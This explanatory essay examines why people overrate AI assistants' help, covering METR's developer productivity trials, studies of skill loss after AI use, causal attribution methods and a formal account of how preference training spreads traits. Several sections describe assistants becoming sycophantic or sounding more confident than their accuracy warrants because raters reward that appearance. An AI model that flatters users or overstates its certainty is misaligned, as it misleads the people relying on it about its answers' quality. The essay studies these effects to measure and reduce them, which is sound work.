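# Why people overrate AI help: separating the effects of training, user psychology, interface and novelty

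## What does it mean to overrate an AI's help, and how large is the gap?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions, draft documents and write computer code. Researchers can compare how much users think this help is worth with a measurement, such as the time a job took or the share of answers that were right. In some settings, users have rated the help more highly than the measurement justified. The reason is in dispute. One possible cause is training, which rewards answers that people like. Others are habits of judgement that people would bring to any adviser, the design of the chat window, and the newness of the tool.

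### The developer trial and its sequels

The clearest measurement comes from a randomised trial of software developers, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do, ran the trial with sixteen experienced programmers. They had contributed to their large open-source projects (software whose code anyone may read and propose changes to) for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly all the tasks, a simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed. When it was, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

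The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After the study, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%, but the tasks on which METR allowed AI took 19% longer. Outside experts' forecasts were even further off, with 34 economists predicting a saving of 39% and 54 machine-learning specialists predicting 38%.

These developers' forecasts for individual jobs correlated with the times those jobs took, at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without, so they could tell a long job from a short one. But they misjudged how AI affected those times. Screen recordings may help explain why. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the output or sitting idle. Some said the work took less effort. Easier work may feel shorter than it is, though the trial did not test this.

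METR's 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. Even at 2%, the developers overestimated the benefit by 22 percentage points, if we take their average belief as fixed. The overestimate is therefore fairly secure for these sixteen people, but it is much less certain that AI slows programmers in general. Becker and colleagues found signs that the developers' familiarity with their projects and the projects' size contributed to the slowdown, and they warn that newcomers to a codebase might see a large speedup. A reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, treats the trial as one of many that researchers might have run. If such trials varied as much as medical and economic ones do, AI's average effect could be anything from 55% less time on a task to 193% more.

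The tools have also changed a great deal. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report on METR's follow-up experiment, which began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both estimates now suggest a speedup, although both intervals include zero.

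METR (2026) nonetheless calls these data an unreliable signal, chiefly because some developers and tasks were missing. More developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Time spent on tasks was also hard to measure, because developers often worked on something else while an AI agent ran. The missing developers and tasks are probably those that AI helps most, so the estimates are likely to understate the speedup. METR thinks it likely that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but describes its data as "very weak evidence" on how much more. The 19% slowdown is best read as a finding about the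 tools of early 2025.

A newer design avoids the problem of refusals by giving everyone an assistant. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants used one of two Anthropic models, assigned at random, and had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that users of the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This speed-up is the gain from using a better model rather than the gain over working without AI.

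Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 software engineers, researchers and other technical workers. It asked in three ways by what factor AI had increased the value of their work, and the median answers fell between 1.4 and 2. For speed, the median answer was a factor of 3. METR gives several reasons to doubt the larger answers. Seven respondents reported a factor of 10 or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees reported the lowest gains of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may be unrepresentative.

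None of this evidence gives a figure for the gap in 2026, because nobody timed the work of the people surveyed. METR knew of only one study, its own 2025 trial, that had collected both beliefs and experimental measurements from the same people on the same metric.

### Perceived minus actual, on one scale

The helpfulness gap is the benefit that people perceive minus the benefit they actually got, with both on the same scale:

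helpfulness gap = perceived benefit − actual benefit

In the 2025 trial, the benefit is the percentage of time saved. The developers believed they had saved 20%, but they took 19% longer, a saving of −19%, so the gap between perceived and actual benefit was 39 points. A negative gap would mean that people underrate the help. People can also overrate help that is real. For example, someone who saves 10% of their time but believes they saved 30% has a gap of 20 points.

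Two estimates about time can still use different scales. A job that takes 20% less time goes 1.25 times as fast, so "20% less time" and "25% faster" express the same belief. The developers' forecast of a 24% time saving is equivalent to a speed increase of about 32%.

Studies also mix different kinds of judgement, which may not agree. People make forecasts before the work, based on reputation and past experience. They give on-the-spot ratings just after reading an answer, before its consequences are known, so these ratings mostly reflect how the answer looks. Estimates made afterwards rely on memory and on imagining how the same work would have gone without the tool. The 2025 trial collected forecasts and later estimates but no on-the-spot ratings. Even these two were not fully comparable, because developers gave a forecast for each job but a single later estimate for the whole study. That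 estimate was only four points below the forecast, when a correct one would have been 43 points below.

Ratings given on the spot are the most plentiful kind of evidence, but the hardest to use for measuring the gap between how much people think an AI helped and how much it did. Suppose people rate an assistant 6 out of 7 for helpfulness and then score 60% on a test of the material. Subtracting one number from the other is meaningless because the rating has no unit, the step from 5 to 6 need not equal the step from 6 to 7, and no point on the scale stands for "no better than working alone". Converting both numbers into standard deviations from their averages does not solve this, because it sets both averages to zero and so removes any overall tendency to overrate.

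Ratings can still show the direction of the gap when two groups use the same scale. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), some participants played a game with an AI's help and then without it. After the unaided round, they rated their own success higher than people who had never had the AI did, but they did not reliably play better. Their self-ratings had risen more than their performance, but it is impossible to say how much more, because the game is scored in discs and the questionnaire uses a different scale.

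To measure the gap, researchers need to compare a judgement with a result in the same units. They can compare predicted time with measured time, provided that they choose at random who gets the AI, because nobody can do the same task for the first time twice. Another measure is the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that people judge to be right. If an assistant gives 40 wrong answers and people accept 18 of them, the rate is 45%. Researchers should also report the share of right answers that people accept, to distinguish a person who accepts everything from one who is fooled only by convincing errors. A third measure is calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. If people think each answer has an 80% chance of being right, and 60% are right, they overrate the answers by 20 percentage points. The last two measures concern the quality of the answers and don't show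 whether the person would have done better alone, since a user can spot every error but lose an hour checking for them.

### Which help counts as actual?

The size of the actual gain from AI depends on how it is defined. METR (2026) separates the gain on the tasks people did before they had AI, the gain on the tasks they choose now that they have it, and the gain in the value of their work. Suppose an engineer splits an eight-hour day evenly between documents, which take an hour each, and code changes, which take five. AI then cuts a code change to one hour but doesn't speed up documents, and the engineer keeps the same split. The old day's output, four documents and four-fifths of a code change, would now take 4.8 hours, a gain of 67%. The new day's output, four documents and four code changes, would have taken 24 hours without AI, a gain of 200%. If the value of a day's work is the square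 root of the product of documents and code changes, it has risen by 124%.

An engineer in this position who reports working three times as fast is right about the new tasks, but a researcher who had timed the old ones would conclude that the engineer had greatly overestimated the speedup. This mismatch could account for some apparent overrating, and METR expected it to push the speed answers in its survey above the value answers. It doesn't explain the 2025 trial well, because developers fixed the list of jobs before random assignment.

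How much an AI helps also depends on when the help is measured. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, and some of the participants had an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-5 that already had the solutions. The assistant was then removed without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Participants with the assistant solved more problems than the control group while they had it. Without it, they solved 57% of the problems, compared with the control group's 74%, and skipped 20%, compared with 11%. The researchers interpreted skipping as giving up because there was no financial penalty for a wrong answer.

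Part of that difference may be an artefact. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with an AI could avoid being dropped by copying its answers. The second experiment therefore screened people with a short test before any AI appeared. The AI group still did worse, but the gap shrank, with 71% solved against 77% in the control group, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, the AI group solved 76% of the final problems after losing the assistant, while the control group solved 89%.

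How people used the assistant seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of those with AI said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the difference in scores may reflect differences between the people in each group. All three experiments lasted about 15 minutes and tested participants immediately, so it is unknown whether the loss would last until the next day.

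Other experiments partly support this. Bastani and colleagues gave high-school students GPT-4 for mathematics practice. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), the students' practice performance rose by 48%, but they scored 17% lower on a later exam without AI than students who never had it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) notes that a tutor version with guardrails largely removed this harm. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) found that students in a mathematical proof course got higher homework marks when they had earlier access to AI support, but it found no significant difference in the exam they sat without it.

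Using AI may harm people's later work without it, but does not always do so. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found that some of the gain carried over to a follow-up exercise without AI, with no sign of harm, though the exercise came immediately afterwards and did not require the same skills on a fresh task. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later.

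A student who says "that helped" after the twelfth fraction problem is right about those twelve problems, but the help may not carry over to the next three. Anyone who claims that people overrate an AI therefore has to specify which benefit they mean and when the researchers measured it.

### How developers make an assistant

Ratings also matter because developers use them to train assistants. Developers start with a base model, a language model trained only to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as if the text were an exam paper.

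To turn a pretrained model into an assistant, developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate examples of good answers. Such examples are expensive to write, and it is often easier to recognise a good answer than to compose one, so developers go on to preference training. They show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They use many of these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer, and then adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known form of this. Some variants learn directly from the comparisons, without a reward model, and others use an AI rater instead of a human one. A model that has gone through supervised fine-tuning, preference training or both is called a tuned model, and nearly everyone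 who talks to an AI is talking to one.

Developers also train models on problems that a computer can check, such as mathematics with known answers or code that must pass tests. The reward then depends on the result of that check. In preference training, it depends on which of two responses a rater prefers. The rater usually chooses without waiting to learn whether the advice worked or the code saved anyone time.

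### Four candidate causes

The first possible cause is appearance optimization, which is training pressure that favours outputs for looking better to a rater than they are, whether or not anyone intends it. It could teach a model to sound surer than it should, or to be sycophantic, agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy.

User psychology could produce a gap even if training had no effect. People may trust any fluent adviser too readily, or assume that a task took less time because it took less effort.

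The interface is separate from the text it carries. People may give more credit to an answer that arrives within seconds, neatly laid out, with a button to accept it, than to the same words on a plain page.

Finally, the novelty effect is a temporary change in ratings or behaviour caused by a tool being new. If novelty were the only cause of the gap, the gap would close as people got used to the tool.

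METR's 2025 trial can't separate the effects of training, user psychology, interface and novelty, because it varied only whether developers were allowed to use AI. The developers forecast a 24% time saving before they started work, but that doesn't isolate user psychology as the cause, because 93% of them had used language models before. Their optimism could have come from earlier sessions with tuned models in polished interfaces, when the technology was new.

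## When would it be right to blame one cause rather than another?

Training, user psychology, the interface and novelty can all act at once, which makes their effects hard to separate. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same difficulty with overreliance, which means accepting a model's output or handing it a decision when its abilities don't justify that. The paper sorts the influences into features of the model, such as sycophancy; features of the system around it, such as explanations or an extra click before accepting; and features of the user, such as biases and experience.

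The helpfulness gap can be treated similarly. It depends on the model, how the user judges help, the interface, and how much the user has already used such tools. Blaming one of these factors means saying how the gap would change if that factor changed and the other three stayed the same.

### Blame needs a comparison

Roughly, a cause is something one could manipulate to change its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* surveys the long history of this idea. A correlation isn't enough to establish a cause. If the heaviest users of AI also overrate it the most, heavy use may have made them credulous, or credulous people may use it more.

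The manipulation also has to be "surgical", meaning that it changes the effect only through the factor in question. The encyclopedia's example is an experimenter who gives patients a worthless drug, and they recover faster because receiving treatment has a placebo effect. Swapping a base model for a tuned one isn't surgical either. The tuned model's answers differ in length, layout and accuracy as well as in how convincing they are, and participants who know they have the tuned model may expect more of it. A cleaner test of appearance optimization would train two copies of the same model, rewarding one for raters' approval and the other for answers that pass a check, and not tell participants which model they were using.

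Which cause to blame also depends on the comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2003) describes a view on which a full causal claim has four parts: one thing *rather than* another causes one outcome *rather than* another. On this view, "training caused the gap" is incomplete. Using a tuned model rather than a base model might widen the gap a lot, while adding preference training to supervised fine-tuning might widen it only a little. Claims about psychology also need a comparison, since the alternative to a hurried user could be a professional fact-checker or the same user with more time.

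### A worked example

An invented example with two of the four factors shows how assigning blame can become complicated. Researchers ask people how likely each answer from a model is to be right, average the replies, and subtract the share of answers that are right. Some people judge as they normally would, while others check every answer carefully. The interface and the users' experience stay fixed.

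| | Careful checking | Ordinary judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model** (30% of answers right) | People believe 30% are right: gap 0 | People believe 35% are right: gap 5 |
| **Tuned model** (60% of answers right) | People believe 62% are right: gap 2 | People believe 80% are right: gap 20 |

Most users have a tuned model and don't check carefully, and their gap is 20 percentage points. Removing the tuning, by giving them the base model, would cut the gap by 15 points, to 5. Removing their bias, by getting them to check carefully, would cut it by 18 points, to 2. Those two reductions add up to 33 points, which is more than the whole gap.

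Nothing has gone wrong with the arithmetic. Starting from the top left-hand corner, tuning alone adds 2 points and ordinary judgement alone adds 5. That leaves 13 points that appear only when a tuned model meets ordinary judgement. Statisticians call this an interaction, and VanderWeele and Knol, in *A Tutorial on Interaction* (2014), give the formula for it, which compares the effect of two factors together with the sum of their separate effects:

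interaction = (20 − 0) − [(2 − 0) + (5 − 0)] = 13

Either change removes all 13 points, so adding the two reductions counts those points twice.

Whether two causes interact can depend on the scale used to measure their effects. VanderWeele and Knol use old data on lung cancer, in which the risk was 0.11% for people with neither risk factor, 0.67% for those exposed to asbestos, 0.95% for smokers and 4.5% for smokers exposed to asbestos. In percentage points, smoking and asbestos together raised the risk by far more than the sum of their separate effects. As a multiple of the lowest risk, their joint effect was less than the product of their separate effects (41 times the risk, when 8.6 × 6.1 would give about 53). If two factors both have an effect, they must interact on at least one of these scales, so reporting an interaction is of little use without naming the scale. Differences in points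 are the natural choice for the helpfulness gap, because the gap is itself a difference and can be zero or negative, which makes ratios useless.

Blame would be easier to assign if the numbers were different. If the gap were 20 points with ordinary judgement and 0 with careful checking, whichever model people used, their judgement would be entirely to blame. If it were 20 points with the tuned model and 0 with the base model, however people judged, tuning would be entirely to blame. If tuning always added 8 points and ordinary judgement always added 12, the blame could be divided in those amounts, because neither effect would depend on the other.

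### Can the 20 points be divided?

In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, the geneticist Lewontin (2006) argued that such shares make sense only when effects add up in this way. If two men lay bricks to build a wall, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each laid. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd. Lewontin was criticizing attempts to say how much of a human trait comes from genes and how much from environment. He thought they confused finding out which of two rival causes was at work with dividing up the result of two causes that work together.

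People still want one number per cause, and a common way to get it is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among partners. You add the causes one at a time, in every possible order, and credit each with the average amount it added. If tuning comes first, it adds 2 points and ordinary judgement then adds 18. If ordinary judgement comes first, it adds 5 and tuning then adds 15.

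- Tuning's share: (2 + 15) / 2 = 8.5
- Ordinary judgement's share: (18 + 5) / 2 = 11.5

With two causes, this gives each its separate effect plus half the interaction.

There is a good case that the method is fair. According to *Explaining the "Why"* (2026), it is the only additive way of sharing credit that meets four conditions. The shares sum to the total, a cause that never makes a difference gets nothing, causes that contribute equally to every combination get equal shares, and when an outcome is the sum of two others, each cause's share of it is the sum of its shares of those two.

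However, fair shares do not predict the effect of removing a cause. Removing tuning would cut the gap by 15 points for ordinary users and by 2 for careful ones. The average cut would be 8.5 only if exactly half of users checked carefully, and there is no reason to expect that split. Georgiades and Varnava (2026), in *CAS*, build an explanatory score on the Shapley formula, which they describe as an "allocation mechanism", but say that anyone choosing an action must go back to the underlying effects.

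*Shapley Sets* (2023) gives an example in which the credit assigned to a cause differs from the effect of removing it. A quantity equals one number plus twice the product of two others. All three numbers average zero, but in the case being explained each equals 1, so the quantity is 3. The Shapley method credits each number with 1 point. Yet resetting the first number to zero would lower the quantity by 1, while resetting either of the others would lower it by 2.

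Averaging over every order is also a choice. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) describes an alternative that changes the causes only in their causal order, starting furthest upstream. Developers train a model before users judge its answers, so tuning would go first and get 2 points, leaving 18 for judgement. But the raters' judgements came before the training that used them, so someone who treated human judgement as a single cause could put it first. Judgement would then get 5 points and tuning 15, a third way to divide the blame from the same four gaps.

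Each cause's share also depends on who is in the study. Tuning widens the average gap by 3.3 points if 90% of participants check carefully, but by 13.7 points if only 10% do, even though the models and each person's response to them are the same. Lewontin made this point about genes and environments, whose apparent importance depends on the mix of both in the population. Northcott later extended his critique, arguing that analysis of variance, the usual statistical technique for such comparisons, is a poor measure of how strong causes are.

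Surveying ordinary users today could therefore lead researchers to conclude wrongly that training doesn't matter. Nearly all of these users have tuned models, so the difference between base and tuned models can't explain why one user has a larger gap than another. In the invented example, all the variation among tuned-model users would come from how carefully they check, yet switching the ordinary users to a base model would still remove 15 of their 20 points.

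### A false choice and a real one

Tuning and judgement also interact in real preference training, not just in the invented numbers, because raters' choices are the model's only guide to what people want. If raters always preferred the better answer, training could not reward answers for merely looking good. But Ibrahim and colleagues, summarising earlier research, report that raters often prefer answers that sound confident, whether or not they are correct. Training will then favour confident wording to the extent that it goes with higher ratings across the answers raters compare.

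Appearance optimization depends partly on a weakness in raters' judgement, and the resulting model's answers then mislead users who share that weakness. It therefore often makes little sense to blame only training or only psychology, because the two produce the error together.

Training can exploit an imperfect reward model by producing answers that score highly but that no human rater would like. Such answers wouldn't impress users either, so they wouldn't widen the helpfulness gap. Training can also mislead users in ways that it didn't mislead the raters. For example, expert raters might reward a terse technical style that beginners misread. But that effect would be accidental, because the raters' choices wouldn't have rewarded the misreading.

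"Psychology" can therefore refer to the habits of raters or of users. Developers could give raters more time, or tools for checking facts, which would change the model that everyone uses. Teaching users to check answers wouldn't change the current model, though it might improve a later one if the developer trains on users' ratings. The two-by-two example varies only the users' judgement, so it can't show the effect of improving raters' judgement.

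The remaining practical question is which change would help most. In the example, careful checking narrows the gap by 18 points, while removing tuning narrows it by 15. Checking also keeps the better model, whereas going back to the base model would halve the share of right answers, from 60% to 30%. A small gap is of little value when the help itself is poor, since even a useless tool has a gap of zero if everyone correctly regards it as useless.

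But no one can order users to check everything. A warning that persuaded one ordinary user in ten to do so would reduce the average gap by only 1.8 points, and checking takes time that may cancel out the benefit of using AI. Retraining a model on better feedback would reach every user at once, and it would do more than the warning if it kept the tuned model's accuracy and removed even a quarter of the 15 points. The order of the changes also matters, because once people check carefully, removing tuning reduces the gap by only another 2 points.

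### What appearance optimization can be mistaken for

A tuned model may get higher ratings than a base model because it is better. In the example, tuning raises the share of right answers by 30 points, so people's estimates should rise by 30 points too. Ordinary users' estimates rise by 45 points, from 35% to 80%, so the gap between their estimates and the true share widens by only 15 points. A study that reported only the 45-point rise would make the real improvement look like deception. So a finding that people like tuned answers more, or accept more of them, is evidence of appearance optimization only if someone has also measured how good the answers are.

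Persuasive style may come from human writing. A base model trains on textbooks, advertisements and forum posts whose authors rarely hedge, and it can reproduce their confident style without any rater having rewarded it. Supervised fine-tuning can reinforce that style if the example answers are confident. Researchers can check this by testing the base model, then testing it again after supervised fine-tuning and after preference training. If false acceptance is already high with the base model, preference training can't have been the original source. It may still have made the problem worse by making the existing style more common.

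The hardest lookalike to rule out is a change in the mix of errors. As training makes a model more accurate, it may remove the obvious errors first, leaving a higher proportion of subtle ones. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, 60 obvious and 40 subtle, and people accept 10% of the obvious ones and 70% of the subtle ones. They accept 34 errors, a false acceptance rate of 34%. If training then eliminates 50 of the obvious errors and changes nothing else, people accept 1 of the 10 remaining obvious errors and 28 of the 40 subtle ones, which is 29 out of 50, or 58%. The rate has risen by 24 points, although no answer has become more convincing and people accept fewer wrong answers than before.

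Ibrahim and colleagues expect errors to become harder to detect as models improve, so this problem is likely to grow. Reporting the number of accepted errors per hundred questions, alongside the share of errors that people accept, helps to reveal it. Researchers can also compare errors of the same kind. If people accept 70% of a base model's subtle errors and 85% of a tuned model's, a change in the mix of subtle and obvious errors can't explain the difference. But experts have to judge which errors are of the same kind, and they should not know which model made each error.

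### What each cause predicts

Acting alone, each of the four causes would produce a different pattern across a set of comparisons. The table applies only if the answers are equally accurate or the analysis adjusts for differences in accuracy.

| If the only cause were… | Base model instead of tuned | Human-written advice | Same text, different interface | Tenth session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Training for appearance** | Smaller gap | Smaller gap, unless the writer was also trying to please | No change | Gap persists |
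| **User psychology** | Similar gap if the answers are equally fluent | Similar gap | No change | Gap persists unless people learn from their mistakes |
| **Interface** | Similar gap in the same window | Similar gap in the same window | Gap changes | Gap persists |
| **Novelty** | Similar gap if the tool seems equally new | Smaller gap if readers know a person wrote it | Gap may grow for a while if the new design feels fresh | Gap shrinks |

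No single column is enough to identify the cause. A gap that persists in the tenth session counts against novelty as the only cause, but fits the other three. Training for appearance would explain a smaller gap for the base model, but the base model may also write clumsily, which puts readers on their guard. Human-written advice is a useful comparison because the model's training can't have shaped it. Psychologists have long studied how people take advice from one another using the judge-advisor framework, in which one person receives advice and decides what to do with it. But human advisers also learn to please, as a consultant might if clients come back only when they feel satisfied. A large gap for human advice therefore doesn't prove that people would overrate any adviser whatever its incentives.

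Interactions between causes complicate the table further. In the two-by-two example, switching to the base model sharply reduces the gap for ordinary users, as expected from the training row, but barely changes it for careful users. Two laboratories could therefore run the same comparison with different participants, and one would conclude that training was the main cause while the other would find that it barely mattered.

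### One experiment for all four

A factorial experiment, which tests combinations of factors instead of changing one factor at a time, could help separate the causes. Researchers would put the same questions to a base model, its tuned version and human experts, and save the answers so that every participant read fixed text. They would first give the base model a few sample questions with answers, so that it answered each question instead of continuing it.

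Researchers would then give all participants the same reference material and randomly assign one group to earn a bonus for each error they caught. The bonus would come closer to changing only how carefully people judge than giving just one group the reference material, which would also supply new information. Researchers would also randomly assign participants to read the answers in a polished chat window or on a plain page. Each participant would judge unlabelled answers from all three sources, so a generally trusting person would affect the results for all three about equally.

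A test of novelty would have participants return for ten sessions. A second group would start when the first reached its tenth session, so that newcomers and experienced users judged the same questions in the same week. Otherwise, the effect of a news story about AI errors could be mistaken for fading novelty. Half of each group would never learn which answers were right, because feedback could also reduce overrating by teaching people to judge better. Most participants would already have used a chatbot, so the experiment could measure only the novelty of this tool.

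Three sources of text, two ways of judging, two interfaces and two levels of experience make 24 combinations, before the split by feedback. Participants would state how likely each answer was to be right and whether they would accept it. A separate group would answer the questions without advice, to show whether the advice helped people do better than they would alone. One large omission is that participants read fixed answers, whereas people normally question an assistant and refine their requests. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that methods built around a single piece of advice capture this poorly.

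The experiment would also have to be big, mostly because interactions are harder to estimate precisely than average effects (Gelman, 2023, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*). To estimate the average effect of tuning, researchers compare one half of the participants with the other. To estimate an interaction, they compare the effect of tuning among careful users with its effect among ordinary users, which requires averages from four quarters of the sample. Each quarter's average is less precise than a half's, and the errors in all four add to the uncertainty. With N participants whose individual scores have a standard deviation of σ, the standard error is 2σ/√N for the average effect and 4σ/√N for the interaction.

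Because the standard error is twice as large, researchers need four times as many people to detect an interaction as big as the average effect. Interactions are often smaller than that. Detecting an interaction half that size requires doubling the precision again, which takes 16 times the original number of people.

The interaction in the invented example is unusually easy to detect because, at 13 points, it is larger than tuning's average effect of 8.5. For simplicity, we assume that each person sees only one combination and that individual gaps have a standard deviation of 40 points. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, researchers would then need about 700 people to detect tuning's average effect and about 1,200 to detect the interaction. If the interaction were 4.25 points, half the average effect, they would need about 11,000. Interactions among three factors are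 even harder to detect, because the standard error doubles from an average effect to a two-factor interaction and doubles again with a third factor.

A team that has already found an effect in one group may need a much larger study to test whether it is weaker in another. According to Data Colada, a blog about research methods, if the first study had 100 people and the new factor cuts the effect by 70%, the follow-up needs 800.

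Small studies often miss interactions and tend to exaggerate the ones they detect. In Gelman's calculation, a study with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half as large, and statistically significant estimates of that interaction are on average more than three times too big. A common mistake, according to Data Colada, is to find that tuning has a significant effect on ordinary users but not on careful ones, and conclude that careful checking protects people. The effect could be the same in both groups and have missed the significance threshold in one of them by chance, so researchers have to test the difference between the two effects directly.

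## How can training on people's ratings make answers look better than they are?

If raters prefer confident answers, preference training can make an assistant sound more confident without making it more accurate. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out exactly when this happens. They study agreement with users' mistaken beliefs, but their main theorem holds for any trait an answer can have.

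### How a reward changes the mix of answers

A language model can give many answers to a request x, each with its own probability. Before preference training, the probability of answer y is π₀(y | x). Shapira and colleagues call the model at this stage the base policy, but developers have usually put it through supervised fine-tuning already, so "starting model" is a safer name. The reward model gives each answer a score, r(x, y).

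Training then looks for new probabilities that make this quantity as large as possible:

average reward − (1/β) × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. The number β sets the strength of training: the larger it is, the more the reward counts and the less the distance does. The best solution has a simple form:

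π_β(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here π_β is the trained model's probability for the answer, exp is the exponential function, and Z(x) is the average of exp(βr) over the starting model's answers. Dividing by Z(x) makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies each answer's probability by a weight that grows with its reward.

Now let g be 1 if an answer has some trait and 0 if it doesn't. The trained model's average of g is the starting model's average of g × exp(βr), divided by Z. Subtracting the old average of g leaves a covariance, which measures whether two quantities tend to be high together:

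change in the average of g = Cov(g, exp(βr)) / Z

The covariance is calculated over the starting model's answers. A trait becomes more common exactly when answers that have it tend to get larger weights, whether because it is useful, because it fools raters, or because it accompanies something else they like.

Suppose 30% of the starting model's answers to a question sound certain and 70% hedge. Both kinds are right equally often, but sounding certain earns one extra unit of reward. At β = 1, each certain-sounding answer has a weight of e, about 2.72, and each hedged answer has a weight of 1:

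share that sounds certain = (0.3 × 2.72) / (0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 54%

At β = 2, the weight is 7.39 and the share is 76%. The answers are no more accurate than before, so users who take a confident tone as a sign of accuracy will overrate them more.

When training is weak, a trait's frequency changes by roughly β times the covariance between the trait and the reward itself, so the trait becomes more common if answers with it earn more on average. Strong training can reverse that direction. Suppose 10% of certain-sounding answers impress raters and earn 3 units of reward, while the other 90% irritate them and earn −1. Hedged answers earn 0. Certain-sounding answers therefore earn 0.6 units less on average, and at β = 0.25 their share falls from 30% to 28%. At β = 1 it rises to 50%, because each of the few impressive answers gets about 20 times the weight of a hedged one.

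Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by drawing N answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. This is called best-of-N sampling, and it has a similar formula:

change in the average of g = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

U is the share of the starting model's answers whose reward is no higher than this answer's, so it depends only on the order of the rewards, not on the gaps between them. If 70% of the starting model's answers hedge, and every certain-sounding answer gets even slightly more reward than every hedged one, the highest-reward answer out of N hedges only when all N do. The share of selected answers that sound certain is then 1 − 0.7^N, which is 51% when N is two and 76% when N is four.

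Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction with public reward models. They used factual questions on which a user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the assistant's answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that gave in to the user and 64 that stayed with the facts. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the replies that gave in scored higher on average. The researchers then applied best-of-N sampling, which draws several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, to an ordinary instruction-tuned model. Drawing more answers made agreement with the user more common on those questions and rarer on the rest. This result partly follows from the method, because the researchers used reward scores both to sort the questions and to choose the answers. But they had sorted the questions using another model's replies, so the pattern at least carried over from one model's writing to another's.

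### When a trait does not spread

For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the covariance formula becomes:

change in share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the share of the starting model's answers with the trait, m₁ is the average weight of those answers, and m₀ is the average weight of the others. In the example at β = 1, this gives a rise of 0.3 × 0.7 × 1.72 / 1.52, or 24 points, from 30% to 54%.

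If raters don't care how certain an answer sounds, and certainty isn't correlated with anything they do care about, m₁ equals m₀ and the share stays at 30%. Both conditions are needed, because training on ratings from people who care only about detail will still make answers sound more certain if the detailed ones happen to sound that way.

A reward that checks correctness makes certain-sounding answers more common only if they are right more often than hedged ones. Suppose right answers earn 1 unit and wrong ones earn 0, however they sound. If both kinds of answer are right equally often, the share of certain-sounding answers again stays at 30%. If certain-sounding answers are right 80% of the time and hedged ones 50%, so that tone is real evidence of accuracy, the share rises to about 35% at β = 1. Training also raises accuracy in this case, to 92% for certain-sounding answers and 73% for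 hedged ones.

Rewarding a model only for correctness doesn't encourage it to express uncertainty honestly, because a wrong answer gets the same reward however confident the model says it is. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) proposes adding a proper scoring rule, a penalty that is lowest on average when the model's stated confidence equals its chance of being right. One such rule, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.24 for stating 60% confidence and 0.40 for stating 100%.

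The share also does not change if the starting model always sounds certain on a question, or never does, because p(1 − p) is then zero and training has nothing to reweight. A tone found in one answer in a thousand would reach only 0.7% at β = 2. Shapira and colleagues reach the same conclusion about sycophancy, finding that training has little agreement to amplify if the starting model gives the right answer whatever the user suggests.

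All of this assumes that the reward model has learned from unlimited comparisons and that training finds the exact optimum. A real model uses the same parameters for every request, so a habit that training strengthens on medical questions could also appear in its answers to legal ones, even if the starting model never showed it there.

### Where the biased reward comes from

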